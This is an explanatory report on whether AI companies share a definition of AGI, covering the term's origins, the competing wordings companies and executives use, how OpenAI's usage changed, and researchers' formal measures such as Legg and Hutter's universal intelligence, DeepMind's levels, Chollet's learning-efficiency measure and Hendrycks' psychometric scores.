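# Whether AI Developers Share a Definition of AGI, and How They Handle Disagreement over Milestones

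## What AGI means, and what a rigorous shared definition requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek all say they are building AGI, according to *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

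Those companies share no rigorous definition of AGI. Each words the goal differently, and the best-known definitions are vague enough that informed people can apply them to the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies. The companies rely on narrower milestones for decisions that cannot wait, such as what to build next or whether to release a model.

A rigorous definition of AGI specifies the tasks, the human comparison, the threshold and the evidence, so that two informed judges would reach the same verdict on whether a system qualifies. A shared definition is one that several developers accept and apply to their own systems.

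### From a paper on war to a company goal

The earliest known use of the term is in a 1997 paper on arms control, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular manufacturing. Gubrud feared that fully automated weapons production would give rival states strong reasons to strike first. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and usable in place of a person in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He cared whether such a system, conscious or not, could run a factory or plan a battle without people, because people get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse.

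Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and others later reinvented it. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he found this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives, and that Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He also saw weaknesses in the term, since no real intelligence is totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means.

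Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), which Springer published in November 2006, used the term for work "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". The field held its first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and its first full conference in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he kept these meetings open to every approach. That suited a small community in which many researchers had hidden their interest for fear of ridicule. A term used to bring such a community together did not need a criterion for when AGI had been achieved, and the early field never had to agree on one.

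Some of the same people made AGI a company goal. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, told a conference that he would speak about ways of building AGI. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter in 2018 and defined it in terms of economically valuable work.

The meaning has since drifted. The journalist George Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people now conflate generality with superhuman ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, distinguishes them. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general though barely articulate. By his definition, AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the field, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first, but neither man is mistaken about what the models can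 do.

### Four things a definition has to fix

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes criteria for deciding whether a definition of AGI could settle a public dispute. The framework is the work of one author, and other raters have yet to try it, so it has to stand on its reasoning. Condensed, it comes to four requirements:

1. The set of tasks: what the system must be able to do, and whether it must act on its own or may wait for a person's prompt.
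2. The comparator: the person or group against whom judges measure the system, such as a median adult or a top expert.
3. The threshold: how well the system must do, and on how many of the tasks.
4. The evidence, and someone to judge it: which tests count, under what conditions, and who has the authority to say yes or no.

An everyday example shows why each one matters. Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether Dana is a good driver. Dana commutes by motorway every day and has gone ten years without a collision, but cannot parallel-park. The first neighbour thinks driving means getting somewhere safely, and says yes. The second lives on a narrow street, has watched Dana try to park there, and says no. Both are honest and know the facts, but they disagree because nobody has settled which tasks count.

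If they agree to include parking, they can still disagree about whether to compare Dana with ordinary licence holders or taxi drivers, how much better than those people Dana must be, and whether a clean record proves anything without an examiner in the car. An official driving test settles all four questions by giving the examiner a list of manoeuvres, a standard for new drivers, a maximum number of faults and the power to fail the candidate. Many people think the test misses what makes a driver good, and they may be right, but they still agree on who passed.

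AGI has no equivalent of the driving test, and the list of tasks is already in dispute. Hassabis has described AGI as a system able to do almost any cognitive task that people can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that this definition isn't general at all, because it leaves out physical tasks such as walking. It also argues that definitions based on performance are impractical because examiners would need an ever-growing list of tasks, and that speed of adaptation to a new task would be easier to measure. Aguilera Briones wants whoever writes the list to fix it before seeing a system's results. Otherwise, a company claiming AGI can pick the tasks its system already does well.

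The phrase "human level" does not specify which people an AI should be compared with, or under what conditions. People differ by education, culture and access to tools, and according to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) there is no standard mix of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources for the comparison. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd argues against using a randomly chosen person, since employers hire specialists for most jobs. A reader replied that a specialist's ability also depends on tools. For example, a mathematician is far stronger with pencil and paper than without, and stronger again with mathematical software. A usable comparison therefore has to specify the tools and time that the people get.

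A threshold for AGI has both depth (how well a system performs) and breadth (the range of tasks it can do). In the scale that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, a "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled people and an "expert" one the 90th, so the choice between those two levels could by itself change the date of AGI's arrival. The scale has only two values for breadth, narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised that as too coarse and proposed five levels of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Popular definitions often use words such as "most" and "nearly all", which leave both depth and breadth open.

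A definition of AGI has to be tested against actual models. Aguilera Briones writes that "a definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed," and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Test conditions matter as much as test questions. Results can change with the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese technology press, reports a gap of up to 37 percentage points between harnesses on one set of problems for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

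A shared definition also requires someone to judge whether a system meets it. For Aguilera Briones, a company's judgment of its own system is a poor public standard when the company profits from it, though not necessarily false. People distrust a safety rule written by the firm it regulates for the same reason. When OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

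### Rigorous and shared are separate properties

A definition of AGI can be precise about the tasks, the comparator and the threshold and still belong to only one group. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper uses a long-established psychological theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten equally weighted parts, which it measures with adapted versions of the tests psychologists give to people. A total score of 100% counts as AGI; GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

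The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues is looser on the fourth requirement because it supplies no fixed dataset. Anyone may assess a model by hand, using whatever good tests exist at the time, so two assessors could reach different scores. The definition is also not a common standard among developers. Aguilera Briones observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each circulate a working definition suited to their own plans.

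Conversely, people can share a phrase, such as "human-level AI", without having defined it precisely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an "illusion of consensus", in which a familiar word makes people think they agree on a goal when they do not. Even a shared written text does not guarantee that people use a term in the same way. OpenAI has had its charter since 2018, yet Huxiu found three of its executives giving different answers about progress towards AGI. One pointed to the end of the year, another put progress at 80%, and the third, the company's president, treated AGI as a matter of mission and spirit.

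Better models may not resolve the disagreement over what AGI means. Aguilera Briones compares three leading proposals and finds that they measure different things: how well a system performs across tasks, how closely its abilities match an educated adult's, and how efficiently it learns a new skill. A test result can show how a system does on one of these measures, but not which measure should define AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the disagreement to conflicting values and want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead of AGI. Todd takes the prospect of AGI much more seriously, but still advises people to say something more precise whenever they can.

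How precisely AGI needs to be defined depends on what the term is used for. Aguilera Briones allows that a vague term can still help people coordinate, and that a definition meant to trigger early precautions can tolerate false alarms. A contract needs a more precise definition. The OpenAI–Microsoft agreements contained an "AGI clause", which changed the parties' rights once OpenAI reached AGI, so money depended on the term's meaning until the companies removed the clause in April 2026.

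### Milestones and the disagreements around them

A milestone is a stated point of progress short of the final goal, which a company uses for planning, publicity or safety decisions. One example, from the forecasting group AI Futures, is the "automated coder", a system that can do all of an AI project's coding and so replace its software engineers. The task is narrow, and managers can see whether the system does the work their own engineers do now. This makes the milestone far easier to judge than AGI, though managers may still disagree about quality.

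A company's safety framework is its published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards and release decisions. Capability thresholds are milestones in the framework that trigger required safeguards when a model reaches them. For instance, a framework might require the company to tighten security before release once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A threshold like that can work without any definition of AGI.

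Jagged capability is very strong performance on some tasks alongside failure on others that people find easy. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, which people do every day. Newer models are uneven too. The AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, considers closer to real office work. Jaggedness is the main reason reaching one milestone is weak evidence about the next. It also makes the threshold in a definition matter more, since the same model can pass a rule that averages its scores and fail one that requires a pass on every task.

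A tactical disagreement is about means, timing or measurement, between people who accept the same goal and plan. Two managers who both want an automated coder may argue over whether a benchmark score is enough or whether the model should first spend a month on the company's real code. A strategic disagreement is about the goal, who should control it, or whether and how fast to pursue it. If one of the managers thinks the company should not automate its own research at all, a better benchmark will not resolve their disagreement.

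When a milestone is vague, it is easy to confuse a disagreement about whether to stop or hurry with one about measurement. Someone who wants to stop may argue for a stricter test, and someone who wants to hurry may argue for a looser one. A precise milestone leaves less room for this confusion.

### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence on what developers mean by AGI comes from several kinds of source, each limited in a different way. Company documents and executives' statements give the official wording, but staff may judge models by other criteria. Formal proposals from researchers show that more exact definitions are possible, but companies don't have to adopt them. Tests of real models produce results that depend on the choice of tasks and the harness. Surveys record what researchers and forecasters expect, but respondents may each have a different AGI in mind.

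Contracts and court records are stronger evidence in one respect, because their wording has consequences for the parties. But they cover few companies, and much of the text stays confidential. Safety-framework decisions let outsiders see how a company applies a written threshold to an actual model, though the thresholds concern particular dangers, not general intelligence. Accounts of internal disputes tend to come from people who left, leaked or sued, so disputes that ended quietly rarely become public. The strongest evidence that a company has a working definition would be finding the same tasks and the same comparator in its public statements, tests and contracts.

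## Definitions in company documents and statements

AI developers word their published definitions of AGI differently, and OpenAI alone has three versions on its website. Executives also give their own versions in interviews, and these do not always match their company's text.

### The wording at each company

OpenAI's definition is the best known. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard is performance at work, and the system must act largely on its own, so a chatbot that answers very well but waits for each prompt would not qualify.

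OpenAI describes AGI more loosely elsewhere. Its About page, under the heading *Our vision for the future of AGI*, calls it "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 post, uses the same phrase. The company's research page, *Pioneering research on the path to AGI*, describes AGI as "a system that can solve human-level problems". Neither phrase mentions work or autonomy. A model that solves a hard physics problem has solved a human-level problem, even if it could not work unsupervised on a project for a week.

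Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Under this definition, matching people is enough, and neither physical work nor the economic value of a task counts. Autonomy is also optional, since Dragan and colleagues describe the ability to act as something that developers could integrate with AGI.

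Google DeepMind has also used stricter definitions. In a paper from the same month, its researchers forecast "Exceptional AGI", a category in the company's 2023 scale, before 2030. According to AI News, this means performing at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning how to learn. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, has spoken of a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". "Most", "a wide range" and "all" are different standards. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues conceded in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that no clear framework exists for measuring progress and that the ambiguity "fuels subjective claims". Shane Legg, who proposed the term AGI two decades earlier, co-wrote both that paper and the 2025 post.

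Anthropic's leaders tend to use other terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, dislikes "AGI" and has said that "powerful AI" could arrive by 2027 (Fortune, 2025). Ben Mann, another co-founder, prefers "transformative AI" and has proposed detecting it with an "Economic Turing Test", according to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026). An AI agent passes the test if it does a job without revealing that it is an AI and the employer then decides to hire it. By Mann's definition, transformative AI arrives once AI can pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by money.

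Mann's substitute term, "transformative AI", already had another meaning. In its briefing on AGI, METR associates the term with social change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which could come well before or well after AI reaches Mann's 50% threshold. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, noting that Claude codes about as well as the company's best engineers. Her evidence covers only one profession, so it does not show that Claude would pass Mann's test, which covers half the labour market.

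Microsoft's executives have described AGI in at least two ways. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, wrote in 2025 that people often see AGI as "the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks". He was describing a common view and did not commit Microsoft to it. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, has tied AGI to economic growth of 10%. METR lists this among definitions based on effects, alongside the reported $100 billion profit test. Statisticians can measure growth, but they can learn little from it about any particular model. For example, an AI could match people at everything while slow adoption kept growth at 3%.

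Mark Zuckerberg has committed Meta to "building full general intelligence" to power its products and services, according to Fortune. The phrase does not specify any tasks or a standard of comparison.

There is less evidence on xAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. METR counts both among the companies that intend to build AGI but doesn't quote a definition from either. For xAI, it cites a news report of Elon Musk predicting "full AGI" by 2029, and for DeepSeek, the company's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Without a definition, anyone judging Musk's prediction in 2029 would first have to choose one.

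The table compares these wordings with the four requirements for a rigorous definition. "Partly" means the wording narrows the question without settling it, and a dash means METR records the goal but no definition.

| Wording | Tasks | Comparator | Threshold | Evidence and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | Partly: valuable work, done autonomously | No: "humans" | Partly: "outperform" at "most" | No |
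| OpenAI, About page | No | No: "humans" | No: "generally smarter" | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 post | Partly: cognitive tasks | No: "humans" | Partly: match at "most" | No |
| Google DeepMind, "Exceptional AGI" | Partly: non-physical tasks, no list | Yes: skilled adults | Partly: 99th percentile, breadth open | No |
| Anthropic, Mann's test | Partly: jobs, weighted by money | Partly: whoever else the employer might hire | Yes: 50% of jobs by money | Partly: employers decide by hiring |
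| Microsoft, Suleyman's description | Partly: every task, no list | No: "human performance" | Partly: match at "all" | No |
| Microsoft, Nadella's growth figure | No | No | Yes: 10% growth | Partly: economic statistics |
| Meta, Zuckerberg's phrase | No | No | No | No |
| xAI and DeepSeek | – | – | – | – |

None of the eight wordings in the table meets all four requirements. Six do not specify a comparator, and six do not specify any evidence or judge. Fletcher and Khan point out that "humans" could mean anything from a randomly chosen person to humanity as a whole. Mann's test comes closest to a usable rule because somebody outside the AI company makes the decision, but it does not specify how many employers must hire the agent or how long the agent must keep the job. The test is also one co-founder's proposal, and nothing in Fletcher and Khan's account suggests that Anthropic has adopted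 it.

Fletcher and Khan regard these definitions as political tools. OpenAI's wording draws attention to paid work and Google DeepMind's to cognition, which lets each company put off the questions its wording leaves out. This reading is plausible and fits the companies' businesses, but the wording alone cannot prove a motive, since a sincere researcher might choose the same words.

### One system, several verdicts

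The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" sounds like something an economist could check. Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks. Seventy are desk tasks, worth $40 in total, and 30 are physical tasks, worth $60 in total. All desk tasks have equal value, and so do all physical tasks. An AI outperforms people on 65 of the desk tasks and on none of the physical ones. A judge could apply the charter in three ways:

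- By number of tasks, the AI wins 65 out of 100, or 65%. That is most of them, so the system is AGI.
- By value, each desk task is worth $40 ÷ 70, or about 57 cents. The AI's 65 tasks are worth about $37 out of $100, or 37%. The system is not AGI.
- By desk work alone, the AI wins 65 out of 70, or 93%. The system is AGI with plenty to spare.

In OpenAI's charter, "economically valuable work" can fairly be read as any work that somebody pays for, which suggests counting tasks, or as meaning that work matters in proportion to its value. OpenAI does not choose between these readings in the charter. It does not exclude physical work either, though a software company might well have desk work in mind.

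The choice of reading also affects whether AGI would require capable robots, which it would only on the value reading. On that reading, an AI that beat people at every desk task would still reach only 40%. The system now wins 65 desk tasks, and to pass the halfway mark it would also need to win seven physical tasks, worth $2 each.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC in August 2025 that defining AGI by the share of the world's work it can do is a problem because the nature of work keeps changing (Newsio, 2025). In the example, if cheap AI halves the price of the 65 desk tasks it does best, those tasks fall to about $19 and the whole economy to about $81. The AI's share by value then drops from 37% to 23%, although the system is as good as before. By this measure, a successful AI could move further from AGI as its use spread.

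The other companies' wordings lead to different conclusions about the same system. It meets Google DeepMind's 2025 wording if the desk tasks are the cognitive ones. It fails the "all tasks" standard that Suleyman described. It also fails Mann's test if each task stands for a job, because 37% by value is below 50%. Everyone in this example agrees on what the AI can do, but judges of a real model could not expect that agreement.

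### How OpenAI's use of the term changed

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Whether the promise applies therefore depends on what counts as success. If a rival were about to build the system in the example above, whether OpenAI had to stop competing would depend on how someone counted the tasks.

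OpenAI's wording soon varied. In 2019, when the company set up a new legal structure to raise capital, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" in *The OpenAI Mission* where the charter has "highly autonomous systems". That may have been shorthand, but the terms differ in meaning. Payroll software, for example, is automated but not autonomous. In the 2023 post, OpenAI described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", which makes it a poor trigger for a promise unless someone specifies where that point is.

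In a joint interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, Sam Altman said people would need to agree on a definition of AGI within a decade, if not sooner, The Decoder reported. Murati defined it as a system that can generalise and take over human work in many areas. "Many areas" is a lower bar than "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's charter.

In November 2024, Altman told a symposium that asking whether something was AGI had become "too coarse" and that OpenAI now tried to use levels of progress instead. In January 2025 he wrote that the company knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", a phrase TIME linked to the wording of OpenAI's charter. In an interview published the same month, he called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS (2025). These last two remarks are compatible only if the traditional understanding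 is clear, but OpenAI had already published more than one definition.

In his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said OpenAI generally meant a system that can handle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This definition requires human-level performance where OpenAI's charter requires outperforming people, covers many fields instead of most work, and omits autonomy. "Increasingly complex" sets no fixed level of difficulty, so it is hard to see what result would show that a system had met the definition.

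By June 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thought the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", and AI Magazine (2025) quotes him adding that the same person will often define it differently. That August, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He still had a personal standard, and judged that GPT-5 had missed it because the model could not keep learning on its own. He has also suggested that AGI may already have "whooshed by" with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. In early 2026, he said at a summit in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close", Mint reported.

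On April 26, 2026, Altman published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It uses "AGI" twice without defining it, whereas the charter uses the abbreviation 12 times. It also omits the charter's promise to stop competing. In the nearest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift of emphasis from AGI towards the concentration of power. The charter is still on OpenAI's website, so the company has not withdrawn its definition or its promise. Altman commits to being transparent about when and why the principles change, but he does not explain whether AGI still has its 2018 meaning.

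OpenAI continued to use the term afterwards, repeating in its June public policy agenda (2026) that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In August Altman told TIME that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), which reported the interview, notes that he placed special weight on a model's ability to invent new things. A year earlier he had said the missing ability was continuous learning. A model could have either ability without the other, so his standard appears to have changed. In September, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era", and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap".

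Altman explains his impatience with the term by saying that several definitions are in circulation and that models have come close enough for the differences to matter. Money is another possible explanation, since the new principles appeared in the same month that OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause from their agreements. The timing is consistent with either explanation.

### Public wording and internal yardsticks

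A company's published text is good evidence of what it has committed to, because anyone can quote it back to the company. One example is the promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a rival. Interview remarks bind a company much less. When Altman speaks of a system that he personally would consider AGI, he leaves open whether OpenAI's board or researchers would agree.

Company documents and public statements reveal little about how staff judge a model. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI showed employees a five-level scale at an all-hands meeting in July 2024, but the company's charter contains no such scale. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, told TIME in 2026 that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae points out that this was an internal estimate, since no universal scale exists for measuring the remaining 20%. Outsiders cannot tell whether Chen based it on a checklist, a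 set of test scores or a general impression. A company might have a precise unpublished definition or none at all, and outsiders could not tell which from its website.

### Whether the word is still useful

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that people should stop using the term "AGI". In a 2026 essay, she accepts that many good concepts, such as love and justice, are fuzzy, and says a fuzzy word works as long as listeners understand roughly what it means. "AGI" met that standard in the early 2000s because every AI system at the time was narrow and far from anyone's idea of general intelligence.

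Toner argues that if AI had progressed smoothly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met the various definitions of AGI at about the same time. Because progress has been jagged instead, systems may meet different definitions years apart. Today's systems already satisfy some and fall well short of others. She notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She would have retired the word in 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but clearly below human level in most ways.

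She instead suggests different wording depending on the speaker's purpose. Someone predicting a sudden change should name the milestone that would cause it and explain why. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, which could set off very rapid progress, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Someone who only means that AI has a long way to go can say "far more capable than what we have today" or "superintelligence", a term she considers vague but still distant enough to be a helpful direction.

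The milestones are the stronger part of the proposal because a company can check whether its own research still needs people, although judges would have to settle what "fully" means. Another of her suggestions, AI as adaptable as humans, again raises the question of which humans. Switching to the term "superintelligence" may help only briefly. A reader who commented on the essay thought that the same cycle of misleading definitions was already starting with that term, and Altman said in New Delhi that superintelligence might be only a few years away.

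The main reply to Toner is that a loosely defined term can still coordinate effort and attention. In a Bloomberg interview, *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman said OpenAI's early recruiting pitch was "just come build AGI". He recalled that it sounded heretical then, so it put off nearly everyone except the talented, original people OpenAI wanted. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CNBC that AGI is a "fantastic North Star for inspiration" that drives funding, although he finds the term unhelpful on the whole and prefers to talk about specific capabilities.

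These examples only partly support the reply, because Altman has an interest in the story and it concerns the years when AGI was far off, when Toner agrees the word was useful. A more recent case is less encouraging. In May 2026 Altman named three priorities for AGI: speeding up research, helping companies, and a "personal AGI" that would help everyone pursue their own goals. According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to 'increase efforts on developing personal AGI'*, many people replied that they had already had a personal AGI in GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had discontinued, and asked for it back.

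Toner acknowledges that vagueness is sometimes useful, as in "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who expects AI to become extremely good very soon. Companies can still use the term "AGI" to recruit engineers and attract investors who would never agree on a test for it. The term works much less well as the trigger for a promise like the one in OpenAI's charter, because someone eventually has to decide whether a rival is two years from AGI.

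## Formal definitions and scales from researchers

Company definitions of AGI leave open which tasks count, whom a system must match and how well it must do. Researchers have tried to be more exact. Their best-known proposals variously measure success across every possible environment, performance compared with skilled people, speed of learning, or similarity to an educated adult.

### Universal intelligence

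In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter wrote that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned that sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything seen so far and picks the next action. It can be a computer program or a person pressing buttons.
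- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- Σ means adding up over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
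- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count most.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter illustrate an environment with a guessing game. In each round, the player wins a prize for correctly guessing how many of two coins land heads. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a sensible player always guesses one. To fit the formula, the prizes can shrink from 1/2 in the first round to 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1. A player who always guesses one can then expect to win 0.5 in total.

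Now suppose both coins always land heads. The same player earns nothing. A second player, who notices the pattern after two rounds and switches to guessing two, collects every prize from the third round on, for a total of 0.25. If the shortest program for the fair game takes 10 bits and the one for the rigged game takes 9, the games' weights are 1/1,024 and 1/512. Across both games, the first player scores about 0.0005 and the second almost 0.001. The formula needs no separate term for learning, because a slow learner misses the early prizes.

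The cap on total reward removes the need to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, as AI researchers usually do, which limits how far ahead an agent plans. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, for example, an agent plans only about 20 steps ahead, and whatever the factor, some task requires planning further.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can compute K for every environment. Suppose a 1,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through the possible environments in order and stop at the first one with a K above 10,000. But that longer program would describe the environment in far fewer than 10,000 bits, so the environment's K could not be above 10,000. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist. Researchers can still find a short description of an environment, but in general they cannot prove that no shorter one exists.

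Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The objection is reasonable, because a preference for simple explanations is not by itself a reason to care most about simple environments. An environment that takes 30 more bits to describe gets about a billionth of the weight. A hospital is complicated, so failing there would barely lower a system's score.

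The formula also includes no human baseline and no minimum score for AGI. Even if someone could compute it, it would rank two agents without showing whether either was an AGI.

### Percentiles of skilled people

Sixteen years later, Legg helped to write a scale that does compare AI with people. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates a system as "emerging" if it equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person, "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare the design to the standard levels of driving automation, since each level also comes with its own risks and its own way for people to work with the system.

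AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, counts as a virtuoso but narrow system. Language models of around 2024 counted as emerging AGI, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), and Todd notes that a 2025 update kept that rating. However, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the rating as competent narrow AI, with no level of AGI reached. That looks like a misreading, though an easy one, because the same labels apply to both narrow and general systems.

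"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, such as translators for translation and bookkeepers for bookkeeping. Nobody has more than a few of these skills at a professional standard. A system that matched the median practitioner at most tasks would therefore be more versatile than anyone alive, yet it would be labeled only "competent". A system could exceed any individual's range of abilities and still fall short of that level.

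Calculating the percentiles requires choosing tasks, finding people skilled at each one and testing them. The scale does not include a set of tests for this.

### Speed of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning puzzles, thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separates skill, which is what a system can do, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. A developer can give a system almost any skill with enough built-in knowledge or training, without making it better at handling something new.

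His measure takes account of three things besides the skill itself. Priors are what the system knows before it starts. Experience is the practice it gets. Generalization difficulty is how far the task differs from anything the priors and experience cover. In simplified form, a system that reaches a set level of skill on a task scores

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks.

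Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game until they can beat a good club player. One needs ten million practice games and the other needs 50. They would score the same on a test of performance. If they started with the same knowledge, Chollet would judge the second far more intelligent. If the second turned out to have a strategy guide stored in memory, its lead would shrink because it started with more prior knowledge.

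Priors are the hard part to measure because a large language model is trained on much of the internet, which may include a close relative of any game an examiner invents. Chollet defines his quantities using the same theory of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter, so they can't be computed exactly either. Test designers use substitutes, such as keeping the puzzles hidden. For ARC-AGI-3, which tests how a system explores and plans in unfamiliar settings, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions taken with a human baseline.

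Chollet says that general AI should be measured against human intelligence, with both starting from similar knowledge, but he leaves open how close to human efficiency a system must come to qualify.

### Ten domains from psychology

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues relies on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many tests and grouping abilities whose scores tend to correlate. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and derived their ten domains from the rest, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

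The scheme divides each domain's 10 points among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Visual processing has four points for perception, three for generating images, two for reasoning and one for scanning a complicated scene. Hendrycks and colleagues published these results in October 2025:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
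|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the definition's official page still listed only the two models, and a paper from that November used the same figures. Hendrycks and colleagues had thought a score of 100 unlikely within a year. Todd guessed in early 2026 that a newer model, GPT-5.4, would score higher, especially on memory, but wouldn't reach 100 in every domain. Nobody has published an official total for a 2026 model, so the 57% score doesn't show how close current systems are to AGI.

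Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with one well-educated adult, a much lower standard than the one in *Levels of AGI*, and explicitly rule out comparison with the combined knowledge of all such adults. However, they mean someone who has mastered everything on the list, which takes more than a degree. Their examples are also specific to English.

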